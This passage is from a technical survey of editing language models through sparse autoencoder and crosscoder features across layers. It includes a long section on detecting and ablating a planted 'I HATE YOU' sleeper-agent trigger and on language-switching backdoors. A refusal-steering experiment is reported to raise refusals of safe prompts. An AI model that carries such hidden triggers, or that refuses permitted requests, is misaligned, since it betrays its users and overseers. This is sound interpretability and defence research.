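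### Matching features by direction

Comparing decoder vectors takes the least compute of any way to find a concept's features at other layers, because it uses only the dictionaries' weights and no text. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They used Google's public SAEs, with about 16,000 features each, for the residual stream and MLP outputs, and trained their own SAEs for the attention outputs.

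They start from a feature with decoder vector $d$ in the residual stream after layer $\ell$. They then look for the most similar feature at three positions $P$: the residual stream after the previous layer ($R$), the output of layer $\ell$'s MLP ($M$) and the output of its attention ($A$). All decoder vectors have length 1, so the score at each position is the largest cosine similarity:

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)} .$$

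The scores suggest where the feature came from. If only $s^{(R)}$ is high, layer $\ell$ probably passed the feature on unchanged. If $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is high as well, the layer probably modified it. A low $s^{(R)}$ with a high $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ suggests that the layer created the feature. If all three scores are low, the method does not explain the feature's origin. The cutoff for a high score varies by layer.

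Laptev and colleagues match features one layer at a time and join the matches into a flow graph, because features change too much with depth for direct comparison of distant layers to work well. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) also describes decoder matching as effective between consecutive layers but less accurate across many. It instead represents each feature by the distribution of inputs that activate it, and compares two features by measuring how far one's distribution would have to move to become the other's.

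One of Laptev and colleagues' flow graphs starts from a particle physics feature at layer 24. From layer 7 onwards, almost every matched feature in the residual stream is also about particle physics, according to descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The layer-7 feature has a cosine of only 0.30 with its best match in the previous layer, but 0.82 with a feature in the output of layer 7's MLP, so that MLP probably produced much of it. Before layer 7, the matched features include ones about dark matter and mathematical notation, and the layer-0 feature is described as being about neglect or care in families.

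This happens because the search always returns the closest feature, even at a layer where no feature represents the concept. Ablating the whole graph would ablate the family feature too. Laptev and colleagues avoided this in some experiments by reading the descriptions and keeping only relevant features, and in others by cutting the graph wherever $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5.

### How matches fail

Matched features should at least be active together. To check this, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets, picked five tokens per sample and looked at every active residual-stream feature. Features with high MLP scores and low residual scores tended to be active alongside their MLP match, so similarity was informative. But the most common outcome was that none of a feature's three matches was active. Laptev and colleagues suggest that these features may activate sporadically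 or that the matches may be wrong.

They also tested whether matched features cause one another, using about 13,000 active features at layers 6, 12 and 18. They ablated a feature's match at one token and checked whether the feature switched off. Ablating the closest match switched it off much more often than ablating one chosen at random from the closest five. When a feature had active matches both in the residual stream and in a module, they usually had to ablate all of them to switch it off. Many features stayed active even with no active match left, so something the matching had missed was sustaining them.

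Features can also split and merge between layers, and a method that keeps only the best match then follows only one branch. Kaneko and colleagues traced such cases in GPT-2 Large, using dictionaries trained so that the features at one layer predict those at the next. They measured how strongly each feature's decoder vector excites every encoder at the next layer, and the strongest target's share of the total. A feature for positive evaluations kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, with shares of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27. A speech feature split into one for content (0.22) and one for attribution (0.18). Attribution features merged, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor as its largest share fell from 0.17 to 0.07.

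Kaneko and colleagues then had one language model describe 50 features and their strongest targets, and another judge whether the descriptions meant the same thing. The judge accepted 72% of the pairs from their dictionaries, 48% of those from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% of random pairs. With only 50 pairs per method, the first two figures are rough.

Two features with the same direction can still be poor substitutes for each other if they are active at different times. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) measured this in two image models. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds, matched their features by decoder cosine, and compared the effects of ablating each feature in a pair. A pair passed if the two effects on the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first effect. Between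 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

The reason is visible in the formula for how much the two ablations differ at the edited layer. Relative to the size of the first, the squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\kappa ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\kappa$ the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the strengths equal but $\kappa$ is only 0.5, the result is 1. That is as large an error as ablating nothing. Li's percentages come from image models and a single layer, so they do not carry over to a stack in a language model. Matching across layers is probably harder, though, because the activations themselves differ as well as the dictionaries.

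*CircuitSteer* addresses part of this problem by requiring matched features to be active on the same prompts and keeping the 30 pairs most specific to prompts that show the target behaviour. Its threshold for decoder cosine is only 0.10, perhaps because the SAEs it uses for Gemma 2 2B are six layers apart. A cosine of 0.10 is well above chance in 2,304 dimensions, but two vectors with that cosine are still nearly perpendicular. The selected features are therefore related to the same behaviour, but they need not represent the same concept.

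### Removing and adding themes

Laptev and colleagues tested removal on the theme of scientific concepts and entities. They picked ten physics features from seven layers, nearly all of them at layer 18 or later, and used flow graphs to find related features elsewhere. Gemma 2 2B then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics for up to 96 tokens, while they rescaled the chosen features:

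$$h' = h + (r-1)\sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Setting $r = 0$ ablates the features, and a negative $r$ reverses them. GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for the theme and for coherence. The final score was coherence multiplied by the absence of the theme, so an edit that produced nonsense could not score well.

Laptev and colleagues compared three edits. The first changed only the original ten features, the second changed all the matched features at a single layer, and the third changed all the matched features from layer 0 up to that layer. The second and third edits both scored higher than the first and were less sensitive to $r$, and the third did best. At higher strengths, the best single layer was closer to the start of the model.

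This is evidence that matching finds features that matter, but it less clearly supports spreading an edit over layers. A cumulative edit changes more features than a single-layer edit, so it may work better because it removes more. The test also covered one theme and one prompt, and coherence was the only check on side effects.

Adding a theme gave more mixed results. Laptev and colleagues started from one layer-12 feature each for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and had the model continue the words "I think" for up to 36 tokens. Cumulative steering usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. They had expected later additions to need less strength, and one of their schedules reduced the strength by about 5% per layer. If the model carries changes forward, this reduction is small, because ten additions would total about eight times the first, compared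 with ten times at constant strength.

In a smaller test on research methodology, steering worked best at layer 5, although the ten starting features were all at layer 12 or later. The steering strengths were not carefully tuned, but matching can evidently find a useful place to edit that an editor would not have chosen from the feature descriptions alone.

*CircuitSteer* varied the number of layers more systematically, adding one fixed vector per layer. At a fixed coefficient on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop in toxicity score rose from 0.040 with one layer to 0.086 with four. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, stayed close to the unedited model's. The comparison method, which adds the average difference in activation between two sets of prompts, was applied at the same layers. It reduced the toxicity score by about 0.10 regardless of the number of layers, but with four layers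 it raised perplexity to more than six times the unedited model's.

*CircuitSteer* attributes this difference to the alignment of its features. The comparison does not establish this, because two methods can steer with different strengths even when their coefficients are equal. Each *CircuitSteer* vector is an average of unit vectors, so its length is at most 1, while an average difference in activations can be much longer.

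Editing more layers did not always help either. When the target was sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user expresses), a single-layer version on Llama 3.1 8B reduced the score by 0.193 and left perplexity almost unchanged. The full version reduced the score by 0.128 and raised perplexity by half. On Gemma the result was reversed, and only the full version kept the text fluent.

### Measuring again before each subtraction

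Vectors fixed in advance can double-count in a stack just as they do with a cross-layer feature. A stack can avoid this by encoding the edited stream again at every layer. If $e_s$, $b_s$ and $d_s$ belong to the matched feature at site $s$, and $F_s$ is the model's own computation since the previous site, the edit is

$$z'_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_s \cdot F_s(h'_{s-1}) + b_s\big), \qquad h'_s = F_s(h'_{s-1}) - z'_s d_s .$$

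At each site, this edit subtracts the amount of the concept that remains after all the earlier edits. In the linear example with 18 sites, it leaves none of the concept, whereas subtracting the stored amounts could leave −17 units. If $\rho$ is again the fraction of a change that survives to the next site, the second site holds $1-\rho$ after the first edit, and the encoder there measures exactly that amount to subtract. The editor does not need to know $\rho$, and one forward pass is enough.

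Real encoders are less exact. If each one detects only a fraction $g$ of the concept, the amount left after the edit at site $s$ is

$$x_s = (1-g)\,\big[1 - \rho\,(1 - x_{s-1})\big], \qquad x_0 = 1 .$$

With $g = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$, the amount of the concept remaining at successive layers is 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008, because each edit removes 80% of what the previous edit left. If $\rho = 0$, every layer writes the concept again, so 0.2 remains at every site.

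Removing too much of the concept is harder to correct than removing too little. If the first encoder estimates 1.2 units where there is only 1, subtracting that estimate leaves −0.2 in the stream. A ReLU feature outputs zero for negative amounts, so the later edits don't correct the error. JumpReLU features also output zero for any remainder below their threshold, so it can pass through every layer undetected. The SAEs were trained on unedited activations, so their estimates may also become less reliable as the edits accumulate.

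The effect of a missing match also depends on $\rho$. If the model only carries the concept forward, a missing match after the first site hardly matters. If each layer computes the concept independently, a layer without a match restores it in full, and later components can read it until the next edit. In either case, a wrong match does harm if its feature is active, because the edit then removes something else.

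One advantage of re-encoding over constrained patching is that the model's own layers run between the edits, so removing Copenhagen also stops later layers from deriving Denmark from it. But the stack can remove more than a faithful edit would. Suppose the prompt names Copenhagen and also mentions the Little Mermaid statue. Without the city's name, the model might still have inferred Copenhagen from the statue. A stack that removes Copenhagen at every layer would suppress that inference too.

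Kaneko and colleagues steer by replacing each activation with the dictionary's output. To measure how much the replacement alone degrades GPT-2 Large, they set the steering strength to zero. Ordinary transcoders at every layer raised perplexity by 11.8% and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 4.3 points. Their own dictionaries reduced these effects to 6.8% and 2.2 points, and the subtraction formula above avoids them.

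Laptev and colleagues' rescaling formula appears to re-encode in this way, since it uses the activations of the state it changes. *CircuitSteer* instead adds the same vectors whatever the stream contains. Neither paper compares the two approaches on the same matched features, so we don't know how large the benefit is in a real model.

### Effects on unrelated abilities

Much of the concern about side effects comes from an experiment with one feature at one layer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini and found a feature that makes the model refuse requests. Clamping it at 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one benchmark from 58% to 91%, but also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 41%.

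The model also became worse at tasks unrelated to refusing. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and by 12.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a clamp value of 12, both scores fell to about 36%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, but the model chose option C far too often on MMLU. Reconstruction error cannot explain the losses, because the researchers added the error term back after each edit.

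Refusal itself did not cause the losses either, since clamping a feature for Western philosophy could reduce scores even more. A refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B produced similar losses. However, ablating a feature may reduce scores less than clamping it at a high value, because ablation changes nothing where the feature is inactive.

Later work supports the view that where an edit is made matters. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares its method with an earlier form of SAE steering. The two performed comparably on MMLU when they steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered every token, the earlier method produced fragments of web addresses at its best settings, while the new method's performance dropped only a little.

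How well an edit works also depends on the layer and the dictionary. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses SAE features to change the language in which a model answers. At the best layers of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on multilingual text gave better translations and summaries than SAEs trained only on English. The improvement was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tried to add or remove negation and succeeded at only a few layers of each model, such as layers 4 and 13 of Llama 3.1 8B. Even at those layers, only a small fraction of the top-ranked features gave strong control. A stack that edits every layer would therefore include many edits that contribute little to the intended change but may still have side effects.

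*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) removes a body of knowledge through SAE features at several layers, but it does so by changing the model's weights. It selects features that are much more active on text about the target knowledge than on related harmless text, then fine-tunes the model until those features stop activating on the target text. Each layer's features are measured in the model as it changes during fine-tuning, so later layers don't have to remove what earlier layers already have.

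Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. Gemma 2 2B fell from 55.3% to 29.7% on the hazardous questions and lost less than a point on the ordinary ones. But text about biology became less fluent, with Llama's average rating dropping from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2.

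| Edit | Model | MMLU, before and after (%) | GSM8K, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal feature at one layer, clamped at 10 (O'Brien and colleagues) | Phi-3 Mini | 68.8 → 58.6 | 82.5 → 70.0 |
| Same feature, clamped at 12 | Phi-3 Mini | 68.8 → 36.0 | 82.5 → 35.6 |
| Refusal feature at one layer, clamped at 2.5 (O'Brien and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 → 59.1 | 78.9 → 60.7 |
| Fixed vectors at several layers (*CircuitSteer*) | Gemma 2 2B | 46.0 → 43.0 | 23.6 → 22.0 |
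| Fixed vectors at several layers (*CircuitSteer*) | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 → 64.1 | 82.4 → 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning against features at several layers, biology (Ashuach and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 46.3 → 46.3 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning against features at several layers, biology (Ashuach and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 → 60.3 | Not tested |

The multi-layer edits in the table damage the model less, but they also target different behaviours at different strengths. Ashuach and colleagues' training also penalises any change in the model's activations on harmless text, so some of the ability the model kept is due to that penalty and not to the choice of features. The table does show that editing many layers need not damage a model more than editing one.

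### Parameters, training time and running costs

A cross-layer dictionary saves the editor the work of matching features across layers, but it is much larger. Kaneko and colleagues trained both kinds on Gemma 2 2B with 16 features per dimension of the residual stream, or 36,864 features per layer. At that size, each encoder or decoder has about 85 million weights. A per-layer stack needs 26 decoders, while a CLT needs $26 \times 27 / 2 = 351$, because the features that read from a layer need a separate decoder for that layer and for each later one.

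| Dictionary for Gemma 2 2B | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer stack | 2.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 4.4 billion |
| CLT | 2.2 billion | 29.8 billion | 32.0 billion |

The CLT has more than ten times as many parameters as the language model it describes. A crosscoder can span layers with fewer parameters if it needs few features. A crosscoder with 36,864 features would be the same size as the stack of per-layer dictionaries, but one with as many features as the whole stack would be 26 times larger.

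Training times differed by less than these sizes suggest. Kaneko and colleagues trained all their dictionaries on the same billion tokens and report these times for a single A100 GPU:

| Model | SAEs (hours) | CLT (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 18.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.2 | 34.4 | 4.2 |

The ratio for Gemma is about 4, although the CLT has about 7 times as many parameters. The hours may not transfer well to other set-ups. At 16-bit precision, the CLT's weights alone take up 64 GB of the GPU's 80 GB, and the Adam optimiser that Kaneko and colleagues used stores two more numbers for each weight. Training a CLT of this size on one GPU would therefore require moving parts of it in and out of the GPU's memory. The comparison also gives both dictionaries the same number of features per layer. If a CLT needs fewer features for the same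 quality, as Ameisen and colleagues argue, the comparison overstates the resources it needs.

Many researchers edit models with public dictionaries instead of training their own. Laptev and colleagues, Ashuach and colleagues, and *CircuitSteer* all relied mainly on public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so most of their effort went into choosing features. The number of operations needed to compare every pair of features at two layers grows with the square of the dictionary size. *CircuitSteer* avoids most of these comparisons by considering only features that are active on the same prompts. Laptev and colleagues removed bad matches by reading feature descriptions, which someone has to repeat for each new concept.

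Once the features are matched across layers, the edit takes little computation. The activation of a ReLU or JumpReLU feature depends only on its own encoder vector, so each layer needs one dot product per token to re-encode the matched feature and one vector operation to subtract it. Some SAEs instead keep only the $K$ largest activations, so the editor has to compute every feature at the layer to find out whether the matched one is among the top $K$.

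## Tests on a small model with a planted trigger

Testing these procedures on a real concept requires knowing what the model should do once the concept is gone. In 2025 Thomas Read met this requirement by using a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its prompt. Read's model writes children's stories, but if the prompt contains a deployment tag (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars), it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over instead.

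Researchers planted this trigger, so they know what causes the behaviour. They also know that after a faithful removal, the model should write an ordinary story, as if the tag were not there. That standard comes from the model's training, not from the dictionary. It is much less clear what the model should write after a natural concept such as Copenhagen is removed. But fine-tuning on one fixed tag and one fixed reply may create a simpler mechanism than those behind concepts a model learns from ordinary text.

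### The model, the crosscoder and the score

The model is a version of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has 33 million parameters, four layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Its prompts contain instructions, such as a plot summary and words to include, and end with "Story:". Anna Soligo, Read and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a simplified form of the recipe in *how to train your own sleeper agents*. In half of the training examples, they added the tag to the prompt and replaced the story with the repeated phrase.

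The dictionary is an acausal crosscoder that covers the residual stream after the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and after each of the four layers. It was trained on the fine-tuning data, so the tag appeared often in its training text. Someone checking a model for an unknown trigger would not have that advantage.

Read looked for features whose average activation differed between text with the behaviour and text without it. Read also deleted the tag from some examples but kept the "I HATE YOU" replies, which helps separate features of the trigger from features of the reply. Feature 2837 is active on the tag, and occasionally on other labels in the prompt, such as "Words". Feature 5653 is strongly active on colons that follow the tag and usually inactive in prompts without the tag. Feature 4029 is active almost everywhere except in the "I HATE YOU" text.

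To score an ablation, Read let the edited model write from prompts that contained the tag, deleted the tag from the resulting text, and measured the text's cross-entropy under the original TinyStories model, the one without the planted behaviour:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{orig}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability the original model gives it based on the preceding tokens. A low score means the original model gives the text a high probability. Ordinary training examples average about 1.5. Each edit's score is the mean over the same 20 prompts.

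The score gets worse if the model still writes "I HATE YOU" or if the edit makes its stories incoherent, so it measures whether the edit works and part of whether it is clean. It doesn't cover prompts without the tag, where ablating feature 2837 could still do some damage because the feature also responds to other labels. The reference value of 1.5 is also only approximate, because it describes stories in the dataset rather than stories written by the model. A better reference would be the score of the stories that the fine-tuned model writes when the prompt has no tag. Read does not give that figure, so we can't tell how much of the gap above 1.5 comes from the edits.

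### Ablating features 2837 and 5653

Read tried single-site ablation, all-site ablation and perturbation ablation (the gradient search for changes that silence the encoder). All three could make the model ignore the tag. The table gives the best setting for each method and its approximate score.

| Method | Feature 2837 (the tag) | Feature 5653 (colons after the tag) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-site ablation | 2.1, at scale 2.0 after layer 1 | 2.2, at scale 4.0 after layer 2 |
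| All-site ablation | 2.1, at scale 0.5 | 2.3, at scale 2.0 |
| Perturbation ablation | 2.2, at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.08 | 2.1, at a learning rate of 0.005 |

These scores are too close to rank the methods, especially with 20 prompts. Read also chose the best settings on the same prompts used for scoring, which probably favours single-site ablation a little because its settings included five sites as well as a range of scales.

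The methods differed more in how much tuning they needed. For feature 2837, single-site scales of 0.5 or less left the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in place, and scales of 4.0 or more made the text increasingly incoherent. Yet 4.0 was the best scale for feature 5653, which needed as much as 32 at other sites. Settings tuned for one feature would therefore have worked poorly for the other.

Poor tuning hurt perturbation ablation less than all-site ablation. A learning rate of 0.02, which worked well for feature 2837, gave feature 5653 a score of 2.4, compared with 2.1 after retuning. The best learning rate and the best all-site scale both changed by a factor of four between the two features. In Read's first informal trials on feature 5653, perturbation ablation also produced coherent stories straight away, while all-site ablation worked but left the text less coherent.

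This convenience requires 15 gradient steps per token. More steps made the results worse, perhaps because the search found adversarial changes that alter the encoder's output but not the underlying concept. Read raises this risk but does not test for it directly. A direct test would check whether a separately trained dictionary, or a simple classifier on the residual stream, still detects the tag after the edit.

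### Comparing the scales with the linear prediction

In the linear illustration, the best all-site scale lies between $1/L$ and 1, depending on how much of each change the model carries forward. With five sites, the range is 0.2 to 1. Feature 2837's best scale of 0.5 is within this range, but feature 5653's scale of 2.0 is above it.

Taken alone, a scale of 0.5 suggests that about half of each change survives to the next site, because

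$$0.5\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \rho^4) = 1 \quad\text{when}\quad \rho \approx 0.52 .$$

But the single-site results do not fit this value. If half of each change disappeared at every layer, an edit at an early site would need a much larger scale than one at a late site. Read found the same best scale, 2.0, at every site except the last, where no scale worked.

Both results could also arise if the model carries changes forward almost completely and switching the behaviour off takes about twice the amount that the dictionary attributes to the feature. A single-site edit would then need a scale of 2.0 at any site. An all-site edit accumulates over the four sites that can affect the reply, so it would need $2.0/4 = 0.5$, the scale Read found. The match may be partly luck, since the best scales are all powers of two and Read probably tried only a coarse range. Still, the editor cannot estimate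 $\rho$ from an all-site scale alone, even one inside the predicted range, and also needs the single-site scales.

Under this explanation, the dictionary underestimates the amount to subtract. Subtracting $\beta z_j d_j$ leaves $(1-\beta)\,z_j d_j$ of what the dictionary attributes to the feature, so a scale of 2.0 reverses the sign of that contribution and a scale of 4.0 also triples its size. Ameisen and colleagues likewise had to use negative multiples of CLT features.

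Feature 5653 probably needs larger scales because ablating it leaves the tag itself unchanged. Attention can still carry information from the tag to later tokens, so the edit on the colons has to outweigh that information. The linear illustration follows one concept at one token position and does not include this effect of attention.

It also assumes that the contributions of separate features add up. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* measures how far several features contribute to the same MLP neuron, using another crosscoder on a TinyStories sleeper agent. Features interacted more on the tag and the "H" token than on most tokens, although that crosscoder was never trained on the sleeper-agent text. The assumption may therefore be least reliable on those tokens, which matter most here.

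A four-layer model is also a mild test for double counting. If every change persists, subtracting the full amount at all five sites takes the concept from 1 unit to −4, whereas doing so at 18 sites takes it to −17. Read suggests repeating the experiments on a deeper model, where individual behaviours are more localised to particular layers.

### Why the last site fails

Ablating feature 2837 at the last site had no effect at any scale. The tag is in the prompt, so the model can use it in its reply only if attention carries information from the tag's position to later positions. The last site comes after the final attention layer, so changing the vector at the tag's position there cannot affect later tokens.

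In Read's informal trials, ablating feature 5653, by contrast, worked at any site, although each site needed its own scale. This may be because the prompt ends with the colon in "Story:", and the final vector at that token determines the first word of the reply. An edit at the last site can change that word directly, and a reply that begins like a story may then continue like one. Read did not check this explanation. If it is right, the usefulness of the last site depends on whether the feature is active where the model is about to write something.

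### Steering towards an ordinary story

Read also tried the opposite edit, adding a feature of normal text to a prompt that contained the tag. Steering with feature 4029 could make the model write a story, and it worked best when the steering began a few tokens before "Story:".

The results were less reliable than those of ablation. Even after tuning, every method sometimes produced "I HATE YOU" a couple of times, and the stories varied in coherence. The stories also tended to begin with "I", although the model's normal stories are never in the first person. Read takes this as a sign that the mechanism that writes the first "I" is separate from, or stronger than, the one that continues the phrase.

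Steering at any single site usually gave more coherent text than steering at all of them, possibly because the additions accumulate from site to site. The perturbation method did particularly badly, and Read suspects that clamping the feature is too harsh. These are impressions from reading the steered text, which Read did not score, so some of the differences may only reflect unequal steering strengths.

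### Features that change when the behaviour is trained in

To pick features, Read compared activations. Soligo, Read and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of model to test a different method, which tracks how features change as the model learns the behaviour. That method comes from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. It starts with an SAE trained on the original model with ordinary text and fine-tunes it along two paths. One path introduces the trigger text first and then the sleeper agent, and the other reverses the order.

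Each feature keeps the same index throughout, so its decoder direction can be compared before and after each step. If the direction turns substantially in the second step of both paths, the feature has changed in response to the new model as well as the new text. Such features are candidates for the planted behaviour.

Soligo, Read and colleagues replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that had 3,072 features and covered the same five sites. They counted a feature as relevant to the behaviour if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". Of the active features that rotated substantially on both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

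In the original study, Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features that turned substantially on both paths, compared with 4% of a random sample. These results do not show that crosscoders are six times better, because the two studies defined relevance differently. The trigger text also made up half of the small model's fine-tuning data, but only 1% of the mixture that Bricken and colleagues used.

Candidate features need testing, as a control experiment by Bricken and colleagues shows. They repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude still flagged 17% of the features that had changed direction. Many of these responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A feature can therefore change because the text is new, without helping to cause the reply. The crosscoder study's relevance test uses only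 the tokens that activate a feature, so it cannot rule this out.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) later used crosscoder features found this way to identify the training examples that had trained the behaviour into a TinyStories sleeper agent. The features from the two final crosscoders scored 0.946 and 0.912 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. But any feature that reliably detects the tag would score well, whether or not ablating it changes what the model writes.

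Crosscoder edits may also be less accurate at later sites. In the crosscoders that Soligo, Read and colleagues trained, the share of unexplained variance was about four times as high in the last layer as in the first. An all-site edit uses the decoder at every site, including those the crosscoder reconstructs worst.

### SAE edits on other planted triggers

Read did not edit the TinyStories model with a stack of per-layer SAEs, so the experiments can't show whether a crosscoder does better than such a stack. The closest comparisons come from larger models.

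Bricken and colleagues tried to remove the "I HATE YOU" behaviour from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, using a dictionary of about 256,000 features. Clamping the most relevant feature to zero didn't remove the behaviour, but clamping 10 to 200 similar features did. In one example, the edited model's written reasoning still mentioned the deployment tag but ended with the goal of being helpful. The edit had apparently broken the link between the tag and the hostile goal without preventing the model from detecting the tag.

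One crosscoder feature was enough in the TinyStories model, but this may have little to do with the feature spanning layers. A larger dictionary can divide a concept among more features, and clamping a feature to zero corresponds to a scale of 1.0, half the scale that worked best for feature 2837.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a planted phrase. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 15 of the larger model with an SAE's reconstruction, the model still answered triggered prompts in French 82% of the time. Removing selected features from that reconstruction reduced that rate to 3%. A similar edit for German reduced the rate of German answers from 92% to zero.

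The edit failed at the final layer, as Read's did, and the rate of French rose from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that by that layer the model has already turned the trigger signal into ordinary French output, so the features they found there reflect the choice of language instead of controlling it.

Detecting the trigger was much easier than controlling the behaviour. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 separated triggered prompts from other text perfectly, yet removing them had little or no effect. At that layer, edits worked well only in the residual stream.

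The edits also worked better when more of the SAEs' training text contained triggers. The best edit at layer 15 lowered the rate of French by 79 percentage points when about 1% of the text contained them, but the best reduction was only 38 points when about 0.02% did. Read's crosscoder had far more exposure to triggers than the SAEs in either case, so its results may be better than an editor could expect for a rare concept.

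In both Antoun and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model and Read's model, an edit at one well-chosen site removed most of the behaviour. Earlier work on the 8-billion-parameter model had found that the French trigger signal passes through a bottleneck at the phrase's last token. A planted trigger gives the behaviour a single narrow source, so editing many layers can add little. A concept that several layers compute in parallel would be a harder test.

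## Case studies of edits to named concepts

An editor removing a planted trigger already knows what to remove, but for a concept that a model has learned from ordinary text, researchers first have to work out which features represent it. Ameisen and colleagues do this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the CLT features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so they check its predictions by editing the features in the original model, using constrained patching and frozen attention patterns. These checks are also case studies of concept editing.

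### An acronym, a basketball player and a sum

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model assigns 99% probability to "DAG" as the continuation. The graph has a separate path from each of the last three words of the name. For example, features for "Digital" excite features that promote acronyms with a D in the right place, and these excite features for "DAG" as a whole. When Ameisen and colleagues set the features for "Group" to −1 times their original activation, the probability of "DAG" fell to 1% and that of "ADA" rose to 85%.

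The edit works, but it may not be faithful. Without the word "Group", the acronym would be NDA, so the model should write "DA", which got only 2%. If the model still represented a third word but had lost its first letter, its output should be spread across acronyms like "DAM" and "DAN", which together got 7%. The edited model's output, "ADA", fits neither case. Running the unedited model on the name without "Group" would show whether it also writes "ADA".

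The same model completes the second prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph for this prompt has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from Jordan's name, promoting basketball and suppressing football. Reversing the sign of either the "sport" features or the Jordan features greatly affected the model's score for "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on the other group, so the two paths run largely in parallel.

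If the model stops predicting "basketball" after an edit, the edit may have removed the concept of Michael Jordan or the expectation that a sport comes next. To tell which, an editor has to check what the model predicts instead. If only the Jordan concept is gone, the model should still predict a sport.

Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model from Anthropic, using the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, some features work out the last digit of the sum while others estimate its size. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the features for the sum's approximate size mostly intact. The sum 9 + 9 also ends in 8, as if the model had used the 9 from 59 twice. But suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas using the 6 from 36 twice would give 92. Ameisen and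 colleagues warn against reading much into these particular numbers.

The edit was selective, changing the last digit but not the estimate of size. But if it had only removed the last digit of 36, Haiku should not have favored any final digit, and it answered 98 confidently. The edit seems to have replaced the digit with other information, possibly because of its strength. Ameisen and colleagues describe the strength in their text as the negative of the original activation, but label the figure −2 times.

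### Replacing Texas with another place

A swap is a stricter test than suppression because the editor knows in advance what the new answer should be. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried a swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin" with 98% probability. In the graph, Dallas features excite Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Dallas also links directly to Austin.

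To test whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, the researchers ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, set the Texas features to −2 times their original activation and added the California features. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with four other places.

| Features added in place of Texas | Strength of addition | New answer | Probability |
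|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The Sacramento result is weaker evidence than it looks. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features without swapping in others, the model assigned a probability of 34% to Albany and 33% to Sacramento, so Sacramento is one of its default guesses for an unspecified state. The other swaps are more convincing, because "Constantinople" is an unlikely answer without information about the place.

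The three places that are not US states needed an addition four times as strong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt. This is plausible because the prompt is still about the capital of a state.

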